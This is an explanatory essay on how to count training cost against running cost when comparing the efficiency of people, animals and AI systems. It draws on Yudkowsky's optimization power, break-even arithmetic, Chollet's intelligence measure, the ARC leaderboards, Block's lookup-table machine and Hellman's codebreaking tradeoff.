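# Counting training cost and running cost when comparing the efficiency of minds

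## What does it mean to charge a mind for its training?

The efficiency of a mind is how much it achieves for the resources it uses. "Mind" here includes people, animals, computer programs and trained models such as the ones behind chatbots. Making a mind takes resources, whether through training, programming, evolution or upbringing, and so does every piece of work the finished mind does.

Comparisons between minds often go wrong over training cost. To charge a mind for its training is to count the energy used to train it as part of the energy used for its later work. A chatbot's answer takes little electricity if we count only what is used after the user presses the return key. It takes more if we add a share of the electricity used to train the model. The same method can be applied to people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has remarked that training a human takes a lot of energy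 too. There are several ways to count training, and the choice can change which of two minds ranks as more efficient.

### Optimization power

A ratio of achievement to cost needs a measure of achievement, preferably one that suits a bee as well as a chess program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed one in 2008 in the essays *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Optimization power is how improbable an outcome as good as the one achieved would be under random choice. To work it out, rank all possible outcomes by the mind's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one the mind reached, and divide by the number of all outcomes. That gives a probability p, and

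optimization power = log₂(1/p) bits.

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, only one is as good as the best, so p is 1/1,024. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, reaching the best outcome counts as 10 bits. The second best counts as 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. An outcome exactly halfway down the ranking counts as 1 bit, and the worst counts as 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

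The figure depends on what counts as random choice. Yudkowsky noted that a solution obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, and that people give such solutions little credit because their own minds reach them without apparent effort. If a person dismisses 1,008 of the 1,024 outcomes at a glance, the best outcome is worth only 4 bits compared with a random pick from the remaining 16. The other 6 bits come from the person's upbringing and priors (what a system knows or is disposed to do before it has any experience of its own), both of which took resources to produce earlier.

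Optimization power alone doesn't account for wasted resources. A reader commenting on *Optimization* objected that if you ignore the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, exhaustive search will usually be the best method. A search that tries all 1,024 outcomes is certain to find the best one, which scores 10 bits, and a cleverer method that finds the same outcome in 20 tries scores no higher. Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. If tries are the resource, exhaustive search scores about 0.01 bits per try and the cleverer method scores 0.5. This definition doesn't specify whether the resources used include the work of inventing the cleverer method.

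### Costs that come once and costs that come every time

The one-time cost of a system is what is spent to make it able to do a task, however many times it is used later. The per-use cost is the extra spent each time the system does the task. Economists call these fixed and variable costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the distinction to companies that adopt AI, where the fixed cost determines whether adoption is worthwhile at all and the variable cost determines the trade-off between the system and human labor on each task.

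Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives emissions figures for both training and running a language model. A response of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the company's assistant causes emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide. The company gives the footprint of training Mistral Large 2 as 20,400 tonnes, but that total also covers 18 months of use, so the emissions from making the model were lower. They were therefore at most equal to the emissions from about 18 billion such responses.

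Yudkowsky's example of a program is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game, and that search is its running cost.

Bees also have something like a training cost. According to *Morphological Complexity as a Floral Signal*, a review of how pollinators deal with flowers with complicated shapes, bees learn such flowers slowly and at first get less from them than from simple flowers with the same reward. A bee that persists handles each flower much faster and remembers the technique for days or even weeks. This one-time training cost is spread over a limited number of visits, because the memory eventually fades.

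London's taxi drivers are an unusually clear human example of the difference between training cost and running cost. Before getting a license, a trainee must learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, which typically takes three to four years (*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*). After that, planning a route takes little more than some thought. The trainee also had to learn to walk, read and drive. Whether that learning counts as training cost depends on the boundary, the line between the costs we count and the costs we treat as free.

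### The break-even count

Write F for the one-time cost, c for the per-use cost and n for the number of uses. The total cost is

F + cn,

and dividing by n gives the amortized cost, which is the per-use cost plus an equal share of the one-time cost:

F/n + c.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero, so the amortized cost falls towards c. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, use nearly the same sum, but let the second cost vary between users. Their example is early speech recognition, where developers trained a system once and then spent extra hours adapting it to each of thousands of users. More recent systems need no such adaptation. They conclude that when a system has many possible applications, it is worth spending more at the start to reduce the cost of each one.

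Now take two systems, A and B. Their totals are equal when

F_A + c_A n = F_B + c_B n.

Moving the one-time costs to one side and the per-use costs to the other gives the break-even count:

n* = (F_A − F_B) / (c_B − c_A).

Suppose system A costs 1,000,000 to make and 1 per use, while system B costs 1,000 to make and 11 per use. A costs 999,000 more to make but 10 less per use, so the break-even point n* is 99,900 uses, when each system has cost 1,099,900 in total. With fewer uses, B costs less overall. Over 1,000 uses, for example, the amortized cost per use is 1,001 for A and 12 for B. Beyond n*, A costs less, and over a million uses its amortized cost falls to 2 per use, compared with just over 11 for B.

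Two systems have a break-even number of uses only if one has a higher one-time cost and a lower per-use cost than the other. If their per-use costs are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the system with the lower one-time cost always has the lower total cost. If one system has lower costs of both kinds, the formula gives a negative result, which can't be a number of uses.

Both situations occur in *H2MT* (Haghifam, He and colleagues, 2026), which compares two methods of preparing long documents so that a language model can answer questions about them. On a collection of scientific papers, the new method, also called H2MT, took 7.5 seconds to prepare each paper, compared with 762 seconds for an older method called RAPTOR, but it then took about 1.09 seconds longer per question. The two methods break even at about 689 questions per paper, or about 441 with a different language model. On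 two other collections, H2MT was faster at both preparing documents and answering questions, so there was no break-even point.

### Four charging rules

A charging rule fixes which one-time costs count and how the uses share them. The table applies four such rules to the toy case.

| Charging rule | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only per-use cost | 1 | 11 | A |
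| Share the one-time cost over all uses | 1,000,000/n + 1 | 1,000/n + 11 | B below 99,900 uses, A above |
| Charge the one-time cost in full to the first use | 1,000,001, then 1 | 1,011, then 11 | B on the first use, A on every later one |
| Rank systems by what it took to make them | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | B |

Counting only per-use cost is common in machine learning. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) reports the usual argument that, with many users, each use's share of the training cost can be very small next to the cost of inference, the computation a trained model does to answer one request. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to estimate n, the number of uses the training cost would be divided among, which isn't yet known for a system still in use.

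Counting all of the training toward the first use fits two real situations, though it seems a perverse way to divide the total. Someone who needs a single answer and has no system yet must choose between a total of 1,000,001 for A and 1,011 for B, and is right to make B. If both systems already exist, only the running counts, which is 1 for A and 11 for B, so someone choosing between them is right to use A.

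Ranking by making cost ignores use, and Yudkowsky's discussion of Deep Blue suggests why people are drawn to it. He wrote that a person who sees an obvious program for solving many problems will find all the solutions together no more impressive than the writing of the program. On that view, winning a thousand games adds nothing to the programmers' achievement. But making cost can count for a system or against it. If a lower making cost is better, B ranks first. An admirer of craftsmanship might instead treat A's million as a measure of how much design went into it, and reverse the order.

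The choice of rule also affects intelligence measured as bits per unit of resource, even when what each system can do stays the same. Suppose each use of A or B achieves 10 bits, and the bits from separate uses add up. Then n uses achieve 10n bits at a cost of F + cn, so the bits per unit equal 10 divided by the amortized cost per use. Counting only per-use cost, A gets 10 bits per unit and B about 0.9. With the one-time cost shared over 1,000 uses, A drops to about 0.01 and B only to 0.83.

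### What the costs are costs of

So far the costs have had no unit. They could be measured in energy, money, time, data or FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computing work). The break-even formula works in any of these units, provided all four numbers use the same one, but the choice of unit can change which mind is more efficient. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list eight kinds of resource that AI systems commonly need, including expert knowledge, human labor and hardware. They argue that a single user with settled preferences can weight these resources and combine them into one figure. When users' preferences differ, one can still look for systems that no rival matches or beats on every count.

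Money is the most convenient common unit because it can measure anything that has a price, but the ranking then depends on prices. If all of A's costs in the toy case were electricity and all of B's were wages, halving the price of electricity would lower the break-even count from 99,900 to about 47,500. For every count between those two, A would become cheaper than B, although neither system had changed.

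Physical units also pose a problem, because they can rank the same models differently. Dehghani and colleagues give figures for versions of an image-recognition model that differ in how finely they cut up a picture. The finest version has the fewest parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 86.5 million, but it needs the most computation, at about 78.5 billion FLOP per image. That is 84 times as much as the coarsest version, which has 95.3 million parameters and needs 0.93 billion FLOP. FLOP counts are also an unreliable measure of energy use. Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, measured the electricity that small models for software tasks drew and found that it did not follow the FLOP count well. Such counts usually leave out the work of fetching and moving data, which also takes power.

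Even for one model, the size of the one-time impact relative to a single response depends on the resource. Mistral AI's large total equals the emissions of about 18 billion responses, the water use of about 6 billion, and the mineral depletion of about 4 billion.

Training time can be measured in hours on the clock or in hours of machine work. *EnerGNN* (2026) describes a learned system for problems such as choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Preparing it for one type of problem took 18.1 hours on the clock. It made up that time against a conventional solver after about 125 problems, which implies a saving of nearly nine minutes on each. But 14.7 of the 18.1 hours were spent generating training examples, with about 80 computing jobs running in parallel. Adding up the hours of every job raises the preparation time to nearly 1,200 hours. If the conventional solver uses one job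 per problem, the learned system needs roughly 8,000 problems to break even in machine time.

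## Which costs do definitions of intelligence count?

Yudkowsky gave his full definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization," in *Measuring Optimization Power* in October 2008. "Cross-domain" rules out specialists such as Deep Blue, which can optimize only chess positions. "Efficient" brings in cost, and Yudkowsky suggested two ways to account for it. One is to divide optimization power by the resources used. The other, in the words of *Optimization*, is to measure the "degree of prior cognitive optimization" needed to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

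These definitions count different costs. Suppose the toy systems A and B each achieve 10 bits per use. If "resources used" means the resources used in running, A scores higher. Prior optimization is design work, so it belongs with the cost of making, which is 1,000,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Dividing the 10 bits by that cost gives A 0.00001 bits per unit and B 0.01, so B's score is a thousand times A's. Yudkowsky's wording can also be read as counting prior optimization in a system's favor, because a result that takes a lot of design to match is harder to achieve. A then scores higher again.

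Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards because of the resources it uses. He wrote that human engineers can't yet build a butterfly, but that they use vastly less time and material than a planet full of competing species.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky quoted and answered him in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Hanson wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how the output of a factory or farm depends on all its inputs. For a chess program, the inputs might be processor speed, memory and a library of stored openings. The function shows how much the output rises when one input grows a little and the others stay fixed.

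Dividing bits by tries can give the same program very different scores for intelligence, depending on how many tries it makes. For example, a program that picks outcomes at random and keeps the best one gets about log₂ N bits from N tries. After 1,024 tries it has about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. After a million tries it has about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try, so its score has fallen about 500-fold. A production function avoids this problem because it describes the whole curve of bits against tries.

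Yudkowsky conceded that his method was naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he thought the 80-bit mind was probably more optimized. A comparison with random search supports him. If random search could test one outcome per operation, a trillion operations would yield almost 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The 40-bit mind therefore does only about as well as this random search. With two trillion operations, random search would reach only about 41 bits, and it would need about 10²⁴ operations to reach 80.

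A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that nobody knows what either mind would do with the other's resources. A production function would show this, but estimating one requires measuring each mind at several resource levels.

Yudkowsky doubted that economics could do much better. Hanson's partial derivatives also divide a small gain in output by a small addition of resources. Economists can add up different kinds of inputs by using market prices, but those prices depend on people's judgment, and a society whose hedge funds judge badly will value things badly. Information is especially hard to value. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if a writer drew on a thousand memories for an essay, it is unclear how many resources the essay used.

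Another reader proposed a definition under which something is a resource only if it could serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. By that definition, the electricity used to train a model is a resource, but the trained model isn't, because answering one question leaves it just as able to answer the next. Because the model isn't used up, the one-time cost of training it can be shared among its uses, but that cost is also easy to forget.

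In the end Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. A takes more resources to make and B takes more to run, so if we count making and running separately, neither ranks above the other. If we count only running, A ranks above B. A partial ordering avoids dividing by a sum of unlike things, but somebody still has to decide which resources to count.

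Yudkowsky's comparison of engineers with evolution also uses the idea of equal resources. He wrote that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. Both would have the same time and number of experiments, but the engineers would start with brains that evolution had already spent 3.85 billion years producing.

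### Ord's ten million bits

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the philosopher Toby Ord described two tasks that each call for an output of 10 million bits. In one, no two neighboring bits may differ, so the only acceptable outputs are all zeros and all ones. (Yudkowsky calls this the alternating-bits problem in his reply, although the bits don't alternate.) In the other, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

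There are 2^10,000,000 possible outputs of 10 million bits, so producing either of two target outputs, one of them all zeros, counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Composing a nice song counts as fewer bits because far more outputs qualify. But composing a nice song is much harder than printing 10 million zeros, which takes only a few lines of code.

Dividing by running cost makes this worse. If printing each bit takes one operation, the program that prints zeros scores about one bit per operation. The mind that got 40 bits from a trillion operations scored 0.00000000004 bits per operation, so by this measure the program is 25 billion times as intelligent.

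Yudkowsky replied that the task only looks easy because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. Someone who could only submit random outputs and be told "good" or "bad" would find the zeros as hard to reach as the count suggests. To capture the human sense of difficulty, he proposed asking how soon a suitable program would turn up in a list of all possible programs. Suppose that the program is 100 bits long and the only one of that length that works. The chance of picking it at random from all the 100-bit strings is 1 in 2^100, so finding it counts as 100 bits, and the other 9,999,899 follow mechanically when the program runs. Anyone who credits the program with all 9,999,999 bits but counts only the work of printing them has omitted the work of inventing the program.

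### Measures that leave out computing, and one that doesn't

Other researchers had already defined intelligence without mentioning resources. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, defined it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version, set out in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

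intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out time, energy and memory, so an enormous lookup table would score the same as a compact program that worked out the same answers. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes the measure as a variant of an ordering of agents from the theory of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns perfectly. AIXI needs too much computation for any real computer to run.

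Learning does affect the score indirectly, through the mistakes an agent makes while it learns. Suppose an environment consists of 100 questions worth one point each. An agent that gets 20 wrong while it works out the rule scores 80. An agent that already knew the rule scores 100, and the formula deducts nothing for any earlier training.

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure that does count computing resources, called "efficient pragmatic general intelligence." It weights environments and goals by how much they matter in the setting of interest, then divides the agent's performance on each goal by the computing resources it uses while pursuing that goal. The measure therefore counts the resources an agent uses to train itself after receiving a goal, but not those used in training it finished beforehand.

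### Chollet's ratio

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He separates the "intelligent system," which does the learning, from the "skill program" that it produces. In machine learning, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. On this view, a network that has stopped learning has no intelligence itself, even if it is very skilled.

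Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The terms are:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.
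- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practice.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that practice supplies and that is new to the system.
- GD stands for generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines the system's starting state with the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples.

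Chollet measures priors (P), experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD) by program length, much as in Ord's example of the zeros. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. A learner's starting state supplies 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2, and practice supplies 400 more, so E is 0.4. If the starting state and the best program for the practice examples together lack 300 of the bits, GD is 0.3, and GD / (P + E) is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.5.

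A slower learner fails to absorb some of the information and has to receive it again. Chollet counts the repeated information toward E because it is still new to that learner. If this raises E to 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.3. A learner whose designer built in 600 of the 1,000 bits needs only 200 bits of practice, but it has less left to work out, so its GD might be 0.1. Its fraction is then 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.125. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by raising P and by reducing GD.

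All the costs in this fraction are amounts of information. P includes whatever a pretrained model (one that has already trained on a large body of general data) knows about a new task, but the fraction leaves out the computing used to acquire that knowledge. If two companies produced identical models and one used a thousand times as much electricity as the other, both models would get the same score.

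The fraction also leaves out n, the number of uses. If 200 bits of knowledge about shapes are relevant to each of 1,000 tasks, and each solution is 1,000 bits long, then P is 0.2 for every task. If the 200 bits were divided equally among the tasks, they would add only 0.0002 to P for each one. Chollet's rule counts all of the relevant knowledge every time. That suits his purpose of finding out how much a system works out for itself, but it means that using broad knowledge in more tasks never reduces the amount counted against each one.

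Chollet controls for priors such as knowledge about objects or numbers, but not for built-in methods of learning, because he wants to measure those methods. He admits that the line between the two is blurred. For example, the brain's machinery for navigation could count as knowledge of space or as a specialized method of learning.

He explicitly left out computing, time, energy and risk, and suggested that other researchers might add them. His list separates the computing needed to run a finished skill program from the computing needed to produce it, a distinction between per-use cost and one-time cost. He thought information was the most useful thing to measure for research at the time, and noted that it often serves as a stand-in for energy. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills,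 but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

No general method can find the length of the shortest program that solves a task, so nobody can calculate the fraction exactly. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommended choosing systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience.

### What the ARC benchmarks charge for

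Chollet designed a test along these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no language and assume only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or very early in life, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet wanted to prevent anyone from getting a high score just by training on unlimited data.

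Systems trained in very different ways have since been tested on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), is at one extreme because it has no training before it sees a puzzle. It starts with a network of 76,000 randomly set parameters and adjusts them until the network can reproduce the puzzle's grids, while minimizing the information needed to describe them. The network fills in the missing answer grid with whatever fits the most compact description of the rest. This takes 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes. CompressARC then starts afresh on the next puzzle, so all the computation used to train each network goes toward a single puzzle.

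Liao and Gu compare it with other methods:

| Method | What it trained on | Puzzles solved | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% | Private evaluation |
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | Public evaluation |
| HRM, a network trained for ARC | ARC puzzles only | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
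| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

The puzzle sets differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the gap between U-Net and CompressARC is large, and both worked under the same restriction on data. The difference is human design. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colors changes the answer in the matching way, and they gave it special operations for shifting shapes and extending lines. They didn't train CompressARC on the benchmark's training puzzles, but they did use those puzzles to improve the design. CompressARC therefore does have a one-time cost, in expert labor instead of computing. The brute-force search solved twice the share of puzzles with no training, but it has the same kind of cost because its programmer supplied the rules.

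Which approach is cheaper depends on whether training cost is counted and how many tasks share it. Liao and Gu report time, not money, so this comparison assumes that the machine costs $1 an hour. Twenty minutes on a puzzle then costs 33 cents, and since CompressARC solves one puzzle in five, each solved puzzle costs $1.67. A hypothetical pretrained model might cost $100 million to train and solve any puzzle for 20 cents. On running cost alone, the pretrained model is about eight times cheaper. If it only solves ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, training adds $250,000 to the cost of each, and CompressARC is far cheaper. The two break even at about 68 million solved puzzles, leaving out the labor of designing either system. But people would also use such a model for other tasks. If the training cost is spread over a billion requests of all kinds, it adds 10 cents to each, and the pretrained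 model is cheaper again. No cost comparison is possible for the four puzzles in five that CompressARC can't solve.

ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the benchmarks, publishes costs beside scores. Its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* plots cost per task against performance and calls the relationship "a key measure of intelligence efficiency." Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That page lists a limit of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each, for entrants in the Kaggle competition. ARC Prize lists the winner of the 2025 competition at 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents a task.

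The leaderboards report the cost of running a system and have no separate column for pretraining. Some of the figures are based on what companies charge for using their models, and that price may include a contribution toward training, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The leaderboards therefore measure something quite different from Chollet's ratio, which inspired the test. His ratio counts the information that went into acquiring a skill, while cost per task mostly reflects the expense of using it. If a model was trained on most of the internet, that training counts heavily against it under Chollet's ratio, insofar as the text bears on the puzzles, but adds little or nothing to its cost on the leaderboards.

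Pretrained models' scores have meanwhile risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 by April 2026, according to TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, a page that collects benchmark results. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and the leading models at first scored below 1%. In July, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati's system Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games at a cost of $2,986 (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*). Developers have access to those games, so the result is weaker evidence of learning than a score on hidden games would be.

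ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions that a player takes, which brings it closer to Chollet's E. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that model's actions with a human baseline on each level it completed. Leading models generally stay within the human range once they have grasped how a game works, which is evidence of efficient learning inside the game. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even in games they solved, as brute-force methods do. The action count leaves out both what the model learned in training and the years the human players spent growing up.

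### A list of neglected costs

Before ARC existed, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argued that researchers should report all the resources used to produce an AI result. They listed eight kinds: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort such as labeling and supervision, computation, network facilities and time. They also wanted to include burdens on outsiders. Companies that replaced call-center staff with phone menus and voice recognition saved on wages, but their customers lost time and got frustrated.

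A review of papers on five versions of DeepMind's Go-playing programs and on 20 systems that learned to play Atari video games found that nearly all reported performance in full. According to the review, none reported the hardware properly, and most of the Atari papers accounted for computation only in part.

The figures were incomplete, but AlphaGo Zero beat the earliest version, AlphaGo Fan, on every measure they could compare. It played better, used less computation and did not learn from human games. For Go, other versions offered better combinations of strength and cost than AlphaZero, a later program. AlphaZero was still a breakthrough, they argued, because it could also learn chess and shogi.

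One analysis illustrates how one-time costs behave with the example of someone who owns two Go programs and tosses a coin before each game to decide which will play. The expected performance is the average of the two programs' performances, but the training cost is the sum of their training costs, because both programs must exist before the first toss.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommended that benchmarks include as many of these costs as possible, and that papers show how performance changes with resources. The ARC leaderboards partly follow this advice by listing running cost next to the score and plotting the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. This is close to the production function that Hanson asked for, but with only one input. Liao and Gu order their comparison by the amount of training data, which is also on the list. Mistral AI's published footprint includes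 the environmental impact of training a model, but no other training costs. Neither the ARC leaderboards nor Liao and Gu's table has a column for expert labor, on which both CompressARC and the brute-force search depend.

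## Can the one-time cost simply be ignored?

The best reason to ignore one-time costs is that nobody can get the money back. If toy systems A and B both already exist, their makers have spent 1,001,000 in total, whichever one a person now uses. Only the costs per use, 1 for A and 11 for B, can affect the choice. Economists call the money already spent a sunk cost.

Charging each use for a share of a sunk cost can lead people to refuse uses that are worth more than they cost. After 1,000 uses, A's amortized cost is 1,001 per use, but another use still costs only 1. Someone who refuses a use worth 5 because 5 is less than 1,001 gives up a gain of 4.

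The argument doesn't help someone deciding what to build, for whom the cost of making the last system is usually good evidence of what the next one will cost. It is also about which system to use, not which is more intelligent. If intelligence is achievement per unit of running cost, a table of stored answers can be more intelligent than the people who worked out the answers.

### Conversations from a list

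In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies, to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so Block imagined a large team with a very large grant listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up.

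Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers that somebody else thought up. The person at the other end of the radio thinks up each answer after hearing the question, but the programmers finish their work before the first conversation starts. Thinking is therefore a per-use cost for the radio and a one-time cost for the machine, so if we count only per-use costs, we leave out all the thinking behind the machine's replies.

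One objection is that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any AI system belongs to its programmers. Block disagreed, arguing that if engineers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. So a high one-time cost doesn't by itself count against a machine in Block's view. He objects to the machine that picks its replies from a list because somebody had already thought of each reply. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's claim that this machine's internal processes show its lack of intelligence, and points to its linguistic behavior instead. Their disagreement doesn't change how much work it takes to compile the list.

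Yudkowsky returned to the example in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where GLUT stands for "giant lookup table." He calculated that a table of all conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each, using a vocabulary of only 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. A table that could replace a human brain wouldn't fit in our universe. He set that problem aside and asked where such a table would come from.

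Yudkowsky's essay is about consciousness, but how the lookup table gets filled matters just as much for cost. The obvious way is to take a complete specification of a human brain, compute its response to every possible input, and record the responses. Yudkowsky compared the result to a cell phone, which can talk about philosophy only because there is a philosopher on the line. Someone might instead pick the right table out of a bin of every possible table, but the selection process would have to recognize humanlike answers. The only way to avoid this work is to draw the right table by luck, and the odds against that are enormous. Optimization power measures this kind of improbability. Dividing it by the cost of a lookup therefore includes everything the table achieves but almost none of the work needed to produce it.

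### Adding two ten-digit numbers

A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers up to ten digits long would have 10²⁰ entries, because there are 10¹⁰ such numbers. At 5 bytes per answer, it would fill 500 million one-terabyte drives. A program of a few lines can compute the same sums by the method children learn at school, adding one column at a time and carrying when necessary.

Suppose the program takes one step per column, so a sum takes 10 steps, and a lookup takes only one. (This understates the work of a lookup, since finding the right entry means reading all 20 digits.) Counting only the steps per use, the table is ten times as efficient as the program. But filling the table by running the program on every pair takes 10²¹ steps. Each lookup saves 9 steps, so it takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ uses to make up for the steps spent filling the table. A computer doing a billion sums a second would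 need about 3,200 years to fill it.

The same reasoning applies to any table filled by running a program. Each entry takes one run, so even if lookups took no computation, the table couldn't break even until it had been used as many times as it has entries. This fits Yudkowsky's advice that programmers should use tables when they will reuse a function often and it has few possible inputs. He also recommended tables when computing is cheap beforehand but expensive later. A table of the products of whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, so it needs at least 10,000 uses to break even. If computing costs a hundredth as much beforehand as it does later, 100 uses could be enough.

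The school method relies on a table too. Children memorize the 100 sums of two single digits and use them in every column. Learning this small table soon saves more work than it took, because the table helps with every addition, however long the numbers.

For ten-digit sums, counting storage would be enough to make the program more efficient than the table. But some things take little space to store and a lot of work to make. The combination of a safe takes up almost no space, yet a burglar might need days to find it. A phone book takes up a lot of space, although each entry took little work. If we counted only storage, the phone book would seem to take far more resources than the combination.

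### Free precomputation in codebreaking

Codebreakers have a practical interest in this problem because they can do much of their work before they intercept a message. Such work is called precomputation. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, applied it to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. A codebreaker could try every key, which takes a great deal of time, or store the result of every key in a table, which takes a great deal of memory. Hellman found a method in between:

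1. Choose a message that the target is likely to send, such as eight blank spaces. Encipher it with some starting key, shorten the result to the length of a key, and use that as the next key. Repeat this a million times to make a chain of keys.
2. Store only the first and last keys of the chain. Make many more chains in the same way.
3. After intercepting the target's version of the message, shorten it and continue the chain from there until it reaches one of the stored last keys.
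4. Go back to the first key of that chain and recompute the chain. If the intercepted value turns up on it, test the key just before that value. Most matches are false alarms, and the search then continues.

Two stored keys represent a million. Hellman's design had about a million tables of 100,000 chains each, with a slightly different shortening rule for each table to limit overlap. The tables would fit on 10,000 magnetic tapes. For a cipher with N possible keys, the method needs roughly N^(2/3) words of memory and N^(2/3) steps to break each key.

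Making the tables takes about N steps, as many as trying every key once. Hellman didn't count these steps because the codebreaker can do them at leisure, but he checked that they were feasible. One chip would need 11,000 years, and his proposed machine, with 10,000 chips, would need 1.1 years. After that it would break 100 keys a day. Hellman spread the price of the hardware over five years of full use and calculated $25 per key, compared with about $5,000 for exhaustive search.

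We can also add the precomputation to his figures. The machine costs about $2,500 a day, so 1.1 years of precomputation costs about $1 million. Over five years of full use, that adds only $5.50 to the cost of each key. The method breaks even with exhaustive search after about 200 keys, or two days' work, so a busy codebreaker can ignore the precomputation with little harm. But for someone who wants to break a single key, the precomputation costs $1 million, while exhaustive search costs $5,000.

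### When free precomputation gives the wrong ranking

Cryptographers often define the security of a cipher by the resources needed for the most efficient attack that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Such a definition is called "non-uniform." An attack may contain any helpful string of bits, known as advice, and the definition doesn't count the work of finding that string. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, call this model unnatural and undesirable for security arguments meant to apply in practice.

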